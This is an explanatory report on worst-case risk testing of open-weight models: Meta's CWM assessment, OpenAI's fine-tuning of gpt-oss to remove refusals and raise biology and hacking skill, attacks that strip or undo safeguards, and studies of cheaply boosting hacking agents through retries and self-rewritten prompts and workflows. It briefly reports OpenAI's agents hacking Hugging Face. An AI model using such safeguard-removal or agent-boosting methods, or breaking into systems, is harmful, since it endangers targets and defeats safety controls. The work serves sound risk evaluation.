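In biology, by contrast, CWM roughly matched the human experts on the three tests in the table that give an expert score, including one on solving practical problems in virology experiments. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, all four models scored below the experts, except on questions about scientific papers when they had a tool for searching those papers. In version 1.1, Meta listed PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty among the skills that could enable its biological threat scenarios. Answering multiple-choice questions as well as an expert is much easier than doing an expert's laboratory work, so these scores don't show that CWM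 could enable an attack. But in an absolute assessment they would be a reason to test further. Here the comparison with other models decided the outcome, because gpt-oss-120b was already available and scored 40.7% on the virology test.

The comparison also leaves out cost. CWM matched Qwen3-Coder on Cybench with one fifteenth of the parameters, so it needs much less memory to run. Meta's hacking scenarios depend partly on how much an attack would cost, so two models with the same score can pose different risks.

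### The missing retraining

Song and colleagues left out malicious fine-tuning because they assumed a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". This assumption might be reasonable for an app, but it is a poor one for open weights, since one expert can retrain the model for everyone else. It also fits badly with Meta's own threat scenarios, one of which involves a well-resourced group of highly skilled people who could hire someone to fine-tune a model.

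The testers knew that retraining was feasible. They cite a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Llama 3 "in minutes", and OpenAI's work on retraining gpt-oss for harm before its release. They say they plan to try fine-tuning in future assessments.

CWM refused none of the biology and chemistry questions in the tests without tools, and 0.12% of the multiple-choice questions on hacking, so retraining it never to refuse would have left its scores on them about the same. In the agent tasks, models sometimes described a solution in general terms without carrying it out, which Song and colleagues think may be an effect of safety training. They saw this several times with gpt-oss-120b on Cybench. If that model could have solved more tasks, CWM was further behind it than the table shows.

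Retraining can also add skill, and the assessment gives no evidence about how much. CWM had already learned from three million records of agents working on software in a command-line environment, so it might improve quickly if someone trained it on solved hacking tasks. The same training would improve the other models too, so CWM might still be behind them. To find out, Meta would have had to retrain CWM and at least one of the other models in the same way and compare them again.

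### What version 2 would add

Version 2 of the framework would fill most of these gaps, because Meta would have to retrain the model before releasing its weights. The task-optimised scaffold would probably use CWM's own tool format and specialist software for debugging and reverse engineering. The guessing in the native code tasks may be the kind of easily fixed failure that the transcript review is meant to catch. A tester could check by telling the agent to use the debugger and rerunning the tasks.

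The 75% threshold that now triggers harder tests applies to each category of task separately, so CWM's overall score of 25% on Cybench does not show whether it reached that threshold in any category. Song and colleagues break their results down by difficulty instead (50% of the easy tasks, 11.1% of the medium and 12.5% of the hard). A model that solves ten tasks out of 40 could still reach 75% in a small category, for example by solving three tasks out of four.

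The new baseline, which leaves out general-purpose AI, would change the argument most. The existence of gpt-oss-120b would no longer be enough to show that CWM is safe to release. Meta would still test comparable models for context, but it would also need to explain why expert-level scores in virology don't amount to a substantial contribution to one of its threat scenarios.

Version 2 may not apply to CWM. Meta trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens before the final stages. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, one fortieth of the framework's threshold of 10²⁶. The framework would therefore cover CWM only if Meta expected it to surpass the company's existing models in one of the risk areas. There was a case for that in hacking in September 2025, since CWM solved ten Cybench tasks and Llama 4 Maverick solved seven.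 A model of the same ability would probably not qualify today, because Meta has since released stronger models.

### How small steps add up

Comparing each new model with those already available can allow a large increase in risk over time. In an invented example, 30% of novice groups can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI, and experts consider 50% intolerable. Developers agree to publish a model's weights only if it raises the success rate by no more than five percentage points over the best model available.

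| Release | Success rate with the model | Increase over the best existing option | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 4 points | 4 points |
| B | 38% | 4 points | 8 points |
| C | 42% | 4 points | 12 points |
| D | 46% | 4 points | 16 points |
| E | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release passes the test, and each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little. The fifth release brings the success rate to the level the experts called intolerable. If 100 groups try the procedure, 50 now succeed, compared with 30 without AI.

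The climb depends on the five-point allowance. If developers published only models no better than the best one available, and measured this perfectly, the success rate would never rise. Meta's argument for CWM comes close to this stricter rule, but version 1.1 allows any uplift that isn't "significant". The measurements are also imprecise. On the virology test, the 95% margins of error ranged from about 6 to 8 points, so a model four points better than its rivals could easily look no better. The next developer could then include it in the baseline.

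Developers who follow no such rule can also raise the baseline, as can the company's own earlier releases. One of the three models that made CWM look unremarkable was Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

There is still a good case for marginal comparison, because a developer controls only the release of its own model. If D is already available for download, withholding an equally capable model protects almost nobody, because attackers can use D. It also deprives researchers of the model's benefits, which for CWM include the chance to study how training on program execution affects coding ability. Even withholding E would prevent only four of the 20 extra successes, since the other 16 come from models that nobody can withdraw.

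Comparing models also requires less of a test than checking one model against an absolute threshold. A tester using a threshold has to know what score corresponds to a serious danger, and Meta said in version 1.1 that the science couldn't yet supply such numbers. To say that one model is no more dangerous than another, the tester mainly needs a test that treats them alike, because questions that are too easy or a time limit that is too short will affect all the models. This advantage disappears when a weakness in the test holds one model back more than the others, as the generic tool format may have done with CWM.

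A developer can avoid some of the trouble by reporting both increases in the table, over existing models and over no AI. The increase over no AI makes it obvious by release C or D that the total is approaching the limit, while there is still time to keep E's weights private. But it doesn't help a single developer decide what to do once others have passed the limit. Withholding a weaker model at that point gives up its benefits for very little safety, so a limit on the total works only if it binds all the developers who might publish the next model.

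## gpt-oss, retrained for harm before its release

OpenAI did the retraining that Meta left out of its assessment of CWM. It released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, seven weeks before Meta published its report. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which is the fullest published attempt to find out how dangerous an attacker could make a model whose weights have been released.

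Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, a measure that is of little use once someone can retrain the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper from the month before, found no evidence in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing them with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Meta's framework. In biology, a High model gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the retrained model fell short of High in both areas, and that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models.

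### The assumed attacker

The imagined attacker knows machine learning, has good software for training models and can collect expert data on a dangerous subject. He has a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. He can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but he can do a lot of extra training on a finished model. Meta's testers assumed a much less skilled attacker for CWM.

This attacker's budget is similar in scale to what a real AI developer might spend on computing to train a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, but the attacker's inability to train a model from scratch must be due at least as much to a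 lack of expertise as to a lack of money.

The High level in biology concerns novices, but such a capable attacker is still relevant because, with open weights, novices can download a model that a skilled team has retrained. That team may not intend harm. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights. That case was outside the study's threat model, and OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker.

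### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The simpler one removes refusals through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. With some adjustment, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

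Other people often do this to open models with far fewer resources. In May 2026 the Financial Times used free software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. At the time, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the most common technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

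These figures don't show how many people used the models to cause harm, and some users have good reasons to avoid refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models blocked its reverse engineering. But anyone testing a popular open model should expect copies without refusals to circulate soon after its release. Tse and colleagues add that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so testing only the released version will be more misleading for a larger model.

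The other kind of malicious fine-tuning builds skill in a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning here too, with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can add skills while largely preserving gpt-oss's ability to reason at length before it answers.

OpenAI trained the model with its tools switched on, so it could practise deciding when to search the web or run a command and what to do with the result. OpenAI already knew from earlier models that browsing substantially raised biology scores. For hacking, it also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, but this brought no improvement. The examples came from a forerunner of o3, OpenAI's main closed model for comparison in the study.

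### Better answers in biology, but weak at debugging experiments

In biology, the model trained on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data, with access to a web browser. Some of the data trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Early versions were furthest behind human experts at this skill, and METR had recommended more training on it.

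The main results come from four tests. The open rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
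| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error in a commonly published protocol | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below | Better than all three |

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. The clearest case is Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model outscored the experts. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but the scores didn't rise.

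The model remained below the experts on both protocol tests, even after the targeted training. METR notes that o3, which OpenAI had rated close to but below High, had beaten the expert baselines in three of four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. If the retrained gpt-oss had reached expert level on that test, OpenAI would have had much less reason to rate it below High.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests, three of which Meta later used for CWM. On average, the retrained versions of gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 and three to five percentage points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

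### Little improvement in hacking

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It had a web browser and a command line with security software installed, and they blocked websites that carried the solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to chain several steps into a complete attack. OpenAI graded four of the five as easy.

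Retraining raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the retrained model three percentage points behind o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that helped most in biology, did almost nothing in OpenAI's hacking tests. gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

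Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills before the release, so a few hundred more exercises changed little. The same weaknesses may also be why gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a solution in Meta's tests without carrying it out. Meta's testers suspected that its safety training was the cause, but the model didn't refuse OpenAI's hacking tasks and often gave up too soon.

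Wallace and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could succeed by repetition alone. They fitted a curve to the pass@k scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. The curve has the form

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the inferred chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones (the square root of 367), because the agent would keep repeating its mistakes.

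The figure of 367 is rough. OpenAI describes 16 attempts per challenge in the model card, so the curve probably extends far beyond the data. The curve is also designed to rise towards 100%, which assumes that the model can eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, even 367 attempts might not be enough. A better scaffold, however, could reduce the number. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but would probably deter one who hoped to stay unnoticed on a live network.

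### Comparisons with models that OpenAI did not retrain

The claim about marginal risk depends on an uneven comparison with the three open rivals. OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss, and used jailbreaks to get round the rivals' refusals. In the main biology tests, it gave only gpt-oss a browser. As a partial check, Wallace and colleagues included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing might add to an open model.

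This unevenness mostly helps their argument. If Kimi K2 can equal the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining, a retrained Kimi K2 would probably do better, and an attacker could use that instead. The comparison is less informative where gpt-oss led, because its lead may come from the extra preparation. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by more than the margin of error even before its retraining, so its release may have added to what attackers could already do there.

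OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the retrained model generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment, and OpenAI relied on them when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI might have reached a different conclusion from the same scores.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, and a model weaker than o3 should be below High as well. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. The retrained gpt-oss beat that version by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests.

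But equal scores don't make the two models equally risky, because OpenAI controls o3 but not downloaded copies of gpt-oss. OpenAI also already offered a more dangerous model than o3, ChatGPT Agent, which it had launched in July 2025 and treated as High capability in biology and chemistry.

### Whether the conclusion survives the study's limits

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had got better results from hierarchical ones, in which one agent assigns tasks to others. Their training data was fairly small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did no additional pre-training, the stage at which a model learns most of its knowledge from large amounts of text. An attacker could use it to put back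 the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out.

The conclusion about marginal risk is fairly sound, because better scaffolds and more data would improve the rival models too, and OpenAI had given gpt-oss a head start. The main uncertainty is how easy each model is to run or retrain, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, so an attacker might choose it over a larger model with the same scores. They also warn that a series of small increases could still end at a dangerous level, as in the invented example of releases A to E.

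The rating below High for hacking is also believable for a model of that time, since gpt-oss couldn't complete even an easy cyber range by itself. The other methods in the study, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Still, an attacker might fix some of the failures, such as the trouble with tools and time limits, with better software, and the study didn't test many ways of doing so.

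The biology rating is the least certain. The retrained model scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, o3 was close to a High rating, and the study's limitations all make gpt-oss look safer than it might be. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model was below High, because OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which it would give that rating. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them.

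METR's review gives some reassurance about the methods. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, the request for criteria. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers and acted on 11. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its published account, and only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days were in scope. OpenAI asked METR about the testing methods, not about whether to release the weights.

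Wallace and colleagues offer indirect evidence about what the missing pre-training would have added. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but it hadn't done the same for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This evidence is weak because the two models may differ in other ways. The comparison also mainly concerns the halving, so it doesn't show what an attacker would gain by restoring the most hazardous documents.

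### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering directly by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different data. For some models, they removed documents that mentioned terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and just as well on unrelated subjects.

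O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers and tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after pre-training could withstand. Those safeguards only suppress knowledge the model already has, so a little training can restore it, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

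An attacker like OpenAI's could, however, use far more than 300 million tokens. The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many. Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the information from outside, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with this kind of retrieval. OpenAI used a similar combination when it retrained gpt-oss with a browser. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking, since it would be hard to remove what a hacker needs to know from a model that has to write good code.

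Methods that try to protect a finished model have a worse record. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues presented one in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first to withstand rigorous attacks. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it as a comparison because two other teams had found that it struggled to resist retraining and made the model less fluent. They also report that attackers can consistently undo such methods within several hundred training steps or fewer.

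Part of the trouble is that some tests of such defences stop after a fixed number of training steps, so they don't show what happens if an attacker keeps training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lets the attacker choose the data, the training method and the number of updates, and argues that defences weaken as training continues. It counts a defence as successful if the model doesn't comply with harmful requests, or if it complies but has lost its general usefulness, since such a model is of little use to an attacker.

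Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler, well-known methods to attack models that had defences against harmful fine-tuning. The attacks' success rate rose from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The defences had prevented the models from learning new harmful behaviour, but the models already had plenty of harmful knowledge from pre-training.

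*Gradient Immunity* (August 2026) proposes leaving most of a model's weights open for retraining and protecting a small part that matters for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. It assumes that attackers won't delete, bypass or replace the protected part, because this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning and anyone with that much money could build his own harmful model. But the attacker OpenAI imagined has over a million dollars to spend and can't build a comparable model from scratch, so breaking the protection might be his best option.

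### A later release tested the same way

When OpenAI published its study, developers had no agreed standard for deciding when to release weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that summer. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

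At least one newer developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has tested an open model in this way. It released the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes its own safety tests, outside testing by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. According to NVIDIA, the tests included versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, much as OpenAI had concluded about gpt-oss.

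Besides test scores, the company considered whether harmful capabilities might be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and sound or because people could easily customise it.

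## How far an attacker can improve an agent with eight GPU-hours

OpenAI built and tested one worst-case version of gpt-oss, imagining an attacker with over a million dollars. Wei and colleagues considered a range of attacker resources in their study of hacking agents, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They gave an imaginary attacker a fixed computing budget and measured how much the attacker could improve an agent in each of several ways. The budget was eight GPU-hours, or eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

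The choice of a fixed budget follows debates about law and policy. American liability rules may require a developer to consider how others will foreseeably modify its model. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would also have covered versions of a model fine-tuned within a set amount of computing. Wei and colleagues also barred their attacker from using outside help, such as a stronger model, because that would make it hard to tell how much of the danger came from the model under test.

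### The agent as two loops

The inner loop is a single attempt at a task. The model and its scaffold take turns, much as in Codex, until the agent solves the task or reaches the limit of N rounds. The outer loop then wipes the agent's memory and starts again, for up to k attempts in total.

Ten attempts of 20 rounds allow as many actions as one attempt of 200 rounds, but each new attempt discards both the agent's mistaken ideas and what it had learned about the task.

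The attacker can change five things in this structure.

| Change | What the attacker does | When he uses the computing | Does it work if he gets only one attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Raises k and restarts the agent until it succeeds | During the attack | No |
| Longer attempts | Raises N | During the attack | Yes |
| Prompt | Has the model study its last failure and write advice for the next attempt | During the attack | No |
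| Training | Retrains the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | Before the attack | Yes |
| Workflow | Has the model rewrite the code that runs each round, and keeps the version that does best on practice tasks | Before the attack | Yes |

An attacker who uses computing beforehand to improve an agent can reuse that agent against many targets, while computing used during an attack helps against only one. To improve the agent, though, he first has to pay for practice tasks and test runs.

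### Targets that an attacker can reset

Wei and colleagues call an environment "non-stateful" if the attacker can return it to its starting point, and "stateful" if it keeps a record of what the attacker has done. For example, someone who has forgotten a suitcase's three-digit combination can try all thousand possibilities, but someone guessing a bank card's PIN at a cash machine may lose the card after three mistakes.

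Whether the target allows more than one try determines which of the five changes help the attacker. More attempts and better prompts both depend on failing and starting again, so they are of no use against a target that allows only one try. The attacker can still give the agent more rounds, though the agent can't undo a bad move, and can improve the model or the workflow in advance. The attacker might build a copy of the target to practise on, but would need to know enough about the target to copy it well.

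Identical copies of a target also count as resets under this definition, so the number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on what they want. A criminal willing to break into any of a thousand companies with the same software has close to a thousand attempts, while a spy who wants the files of one company may have only one.

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement unusually well, because attackers can usually tell when they have succeeded and can use the proceeds to pay for the computing. Ransomware victims alone pay attackers an estimated total of more than a billion dollars a year.

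### The experiment

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, with an agent scaffold built for New York University's hacking exercises. They removed the tool that let the agent give up.

Most of the tests used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a security competition for high-school students. Ten were unsuitable, mostly because they needed a server that no longer existed. The researchers divided the other 90 into 54 practice exercises and 36 test exercises, using the basic agent's success rate on each to make the two groups equally difficult. The attacker could use the practice exercises for training and choosing a workflow.

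With one attempt of 20 rounds, the basic agent solved 58% of the test exercises on average. Within eight GPU-hours, the best of the five changes raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more exercises out of 36. The budget covered the whole test set, so the attacker spent about a dollar per exercise.

The changes all draw on the same eight GPU-hours. That is enough for 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds each but only five of 50 rounds each, or for 15 attempts if the model also rewrites its prompt each time. An attacker who first retrains the model or searches for a better workflow has enough left for at most three attempts.

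### Better prompts against plain repetition

Rewriting the prompt helped most. After each failure, the model read the record of what it had done and wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold added this advice to the next prompt. Rewriting the prompt this way took only one extra model call per attempt.

The paper's counts of failed exercises make it possible to compare the changes, although they don't all use the full budget.

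| Agent | Average number of test exercises solved, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one attempt of 20 rounds | 19.8 |
| One attempt of 30 rounds | 20.9 |
| Retrained, five passes through the data | 19.2 |
| Retrained, ten passes | 19.4 |
| Workflow after two rewrites | 22.8 |
| Workflow after nine rewrites | 22.6 |
| Ten plain attempts | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts with a rewritten prompt each time | 29.3 |

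(The figure for ten plain attempts comes from a separate estimate, in which a single attempt solves 20.9 exercises. That matches the published baseline of 58%.)

Prompt rewriting never led plain repetition by more than one exercise in the first ten attempts, and by the tenth the lead was only 0.3. Ten plain attempts gave a relative gain of about 39%, so most of the headline figure comes from comparing many attempts with one. Reporting only pass@1 for this agent would badly understate what an attacker could do with it, but reporting pass@10, as Meta now does in its screening test for hacking, would have captured nearly all of the gain.

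Wei and colleagues make the stronger claim that scores from plain repetition understate an agent's full potential, because even a simple change of prompt does better. Their results support this only weakly. The evidence is better when compute is taken into account, because they rank prompt rewriting first within the budget even though it allows fewer than half as many attempts as plain repetition.

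### When the attacker gets one attempt

Without resets, the gains were much smaller. The best single-attempt result in the table came from the rewritten workflow, which solved three more exercises than the basic agent, a relative gain of about 15%. The basic agent failed about three exercises per run because the scaffold couldn't read its output. The new workflow eliminated this problem, which accounts for part of the gain.

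Each workflow rewrite took about two GPU-hours, nearly all of it for testing the new version on the practice exercises. Eight GPU-hours therefore allowed three rewrites and a final test. The limit of three probably made little difference, because the workflow did no better after nine rewrites than after two.

Making attempts longer stopped helping at 40 rounds, which used about 2.5 GPU-hours. Beyond that, the agent often repeated the same command until it ran out of rounds.

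Retraining took 7.1 GPU-hours, almost the entire budget, and the evidence that it worked is mixed. The researchers retrained the model on the 33 successes from the agent's first run through the practice exercises. They report that five passes through this data made the model consistently better on the test exercises, but their failure counts show the retrained model solving slightly fewer exercises than the original. Ten passes also made the model's attempts more alike. It got stuck on one idea twice as often as before, so it gained less from being run again. An attacker with this budget and only 33 examples would do better not to retrain the model, but this is weak evidence about an attacker like OpenAI's, who has expert data and far more computing.

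### Harder exercises

Wei and colleagues also ran the agent on the 40 tasks of Cybench and on 200 exercises from New York University's annual student competition, varying only the number and length of attempts. Increasing either raised the scores, with diminishing gains.

Before any improvements, the agent solved an average of only 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6.5 of the 200 university exercises with a limit of 20 rounds per run. With a limit of 30 rounds, the averages were almost the same, at 2.5 and 6.8.

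The failure counts suggest why. When the limit on Cybench rose from 10 rounds to 30, the number of tasks the agent failed because it ran out of rounds fell by half. But failures from output that the scaffold couldn't read rose from 5.8 tasks per run to 14.7, and failures from overfilling the context window rose from 2.0 to 5.9. The model seems to have handled the longer conversations poorly, and this scaffold couldn't shorten old messages. A different scaffold might have let the agent use the extra rounds better.

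The 40% gain applies to exercises for school students, and the agent could already solve more than half of them. The study doesn't show that spending $36 would make the agent 40% better at professional tasks, let alone at breaking into a company.

### How much the result depends on the test

The test set has only 36 exercises, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points of the score. The published margins of error cover variation between runs but not the choice of exercises, and a different set of 36 might have given a noticeably different gain.

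The researchers counted only the agent's first attempt, but this condition was also milder than attacking a real target that keeps a record, because nothing in these exercises locked an account or alerted a guard when the agent made a mistake. In a defended network, a longer attempt gives the agent more time to succeed but also makes it more likely that defenders will notice.

In these exercises, a checking tool shows the agent at once whether it has succeeded. Wei and colleagues think real attackers have an equally clear signal. For some goals they do, since a person who has opened a locked file knows it. It is harder for them to tell whether a stolen document is the valuable one, whether an intrusion has gone unnoticed, or whether a failed attempt was close to working.

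In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities measured how much such a signal helps on tasks other than hacking. They let six models submit repeated answers, telling them in one condition whether each answer was correct and in the other only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions for experts, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with the signal and 9.3 without it. On a set of real software problems the difference was smaller, 16.0 points against 12.7, and on three other tests it wasn't statistically significant.

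Even the lower figures overstate how well a model does without a signal of which answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, but an attacker without that signal would have to pick one. The gain from repetition on the school exercises is therefore likely to be an overestimate where the signal is weak.

In other respects the study understates what an attacker could do. Its attacker had no web browser, no reinforcement learning, and no human to read the failed attempts and suggest a better approach. Real attackers could have all three. The rule against outside help makes it easier to attribute the danger to the model, but real attackers don't have to follow it.

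Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least raise the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. They also recommend separate assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that an attacker can't. They reviewed seven earlier benchmarks and pre-release assessments, including OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some had varied the number or length of attempts, but none had let the agent improve its own prompt, training or workflow.

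### Stronger models in 2026

The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is now old and weak. It solved about 6.5% of tasks in an average run. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 39 Cybench tasks with a simple scaffold and two main tools, a command line and Python. It solved 76.1% of them with a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10.

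The two results aren't strictly comparable. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per attempt and limited cost instead of rounds. DeepSeek made about 96 tool calls per attempt under the lower limit and 145 under the higher one, so a cap of 20 rounds would have cut off much of its work. Still, the gap is so wide that switching to a newer model almost certainly helps an attacker more than any of the five changes did. Wei and colleagues leave out switching models because they want to know how dangerous a given model can become.

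A model that starts at 76% cannot make a relative gain of 40%, because its score would exceed 100%. Testers who want to measure how much a compute budget can improve a strong model have to use harder tasks, or they will find a small gain only because there was little left to solve.

Newer models may also depend less on being able to restart. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones using the same total amount of text. The ten short runs did better on average in all five tests, but their advantage tended to shrink with newer models. On a small set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newer models did better in the single long run. If hacking follows the same pattern, limiting an attacker to one attempt will protect a target less than it did against Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. One weakness of the comparison is that a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run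 without penalty, which a cash machine would not allow.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested self-improvement directly in *CyberEvolver*, using four stronger models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their system makes two of the five changes, to the prompt and the workflow, during the attack. After a failed attempt, the model summarises what happened, diagnoses the failure and scores the attempt's progress. It then revises four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the way the scaffold filters results, and a library of notes on particular kinds of problem. The system runs several versions of the agent at once, drops those that make the least progress, and stops after at most 16 attempts.

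The revised agents solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks on average than the original agent did with 16 plain attempts, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. The tests covered student competition exercises, simulated break-ins and known flaws in real software. Every model improved on every test, but the gains ranged from 5 to 39 points, and the largest was on a set of only 33 tasks.

An attacker may gain more by using his computing on the particular target than by using it beforehand. Fan and colleagues also tried an existing method in which an agent builds up written advice from its failures. Kimi-K2.5 scored 34.4% on the student exercises with advice collected across many different tasks, and 43.2% with advice collected on each task separately. The comparison isn't even, because the second version had 16 attempts and the first only four. But the result fits the earlier study, in which most of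 the gain came from working on the particular target. An attacker can do that only if he can start again on that target.

*CyberEvolver* doesn't show what retraining would add, because it never changed the models' weights. It also relied on the same clear signal of success and on targets that the agent could attack again from the beginning.

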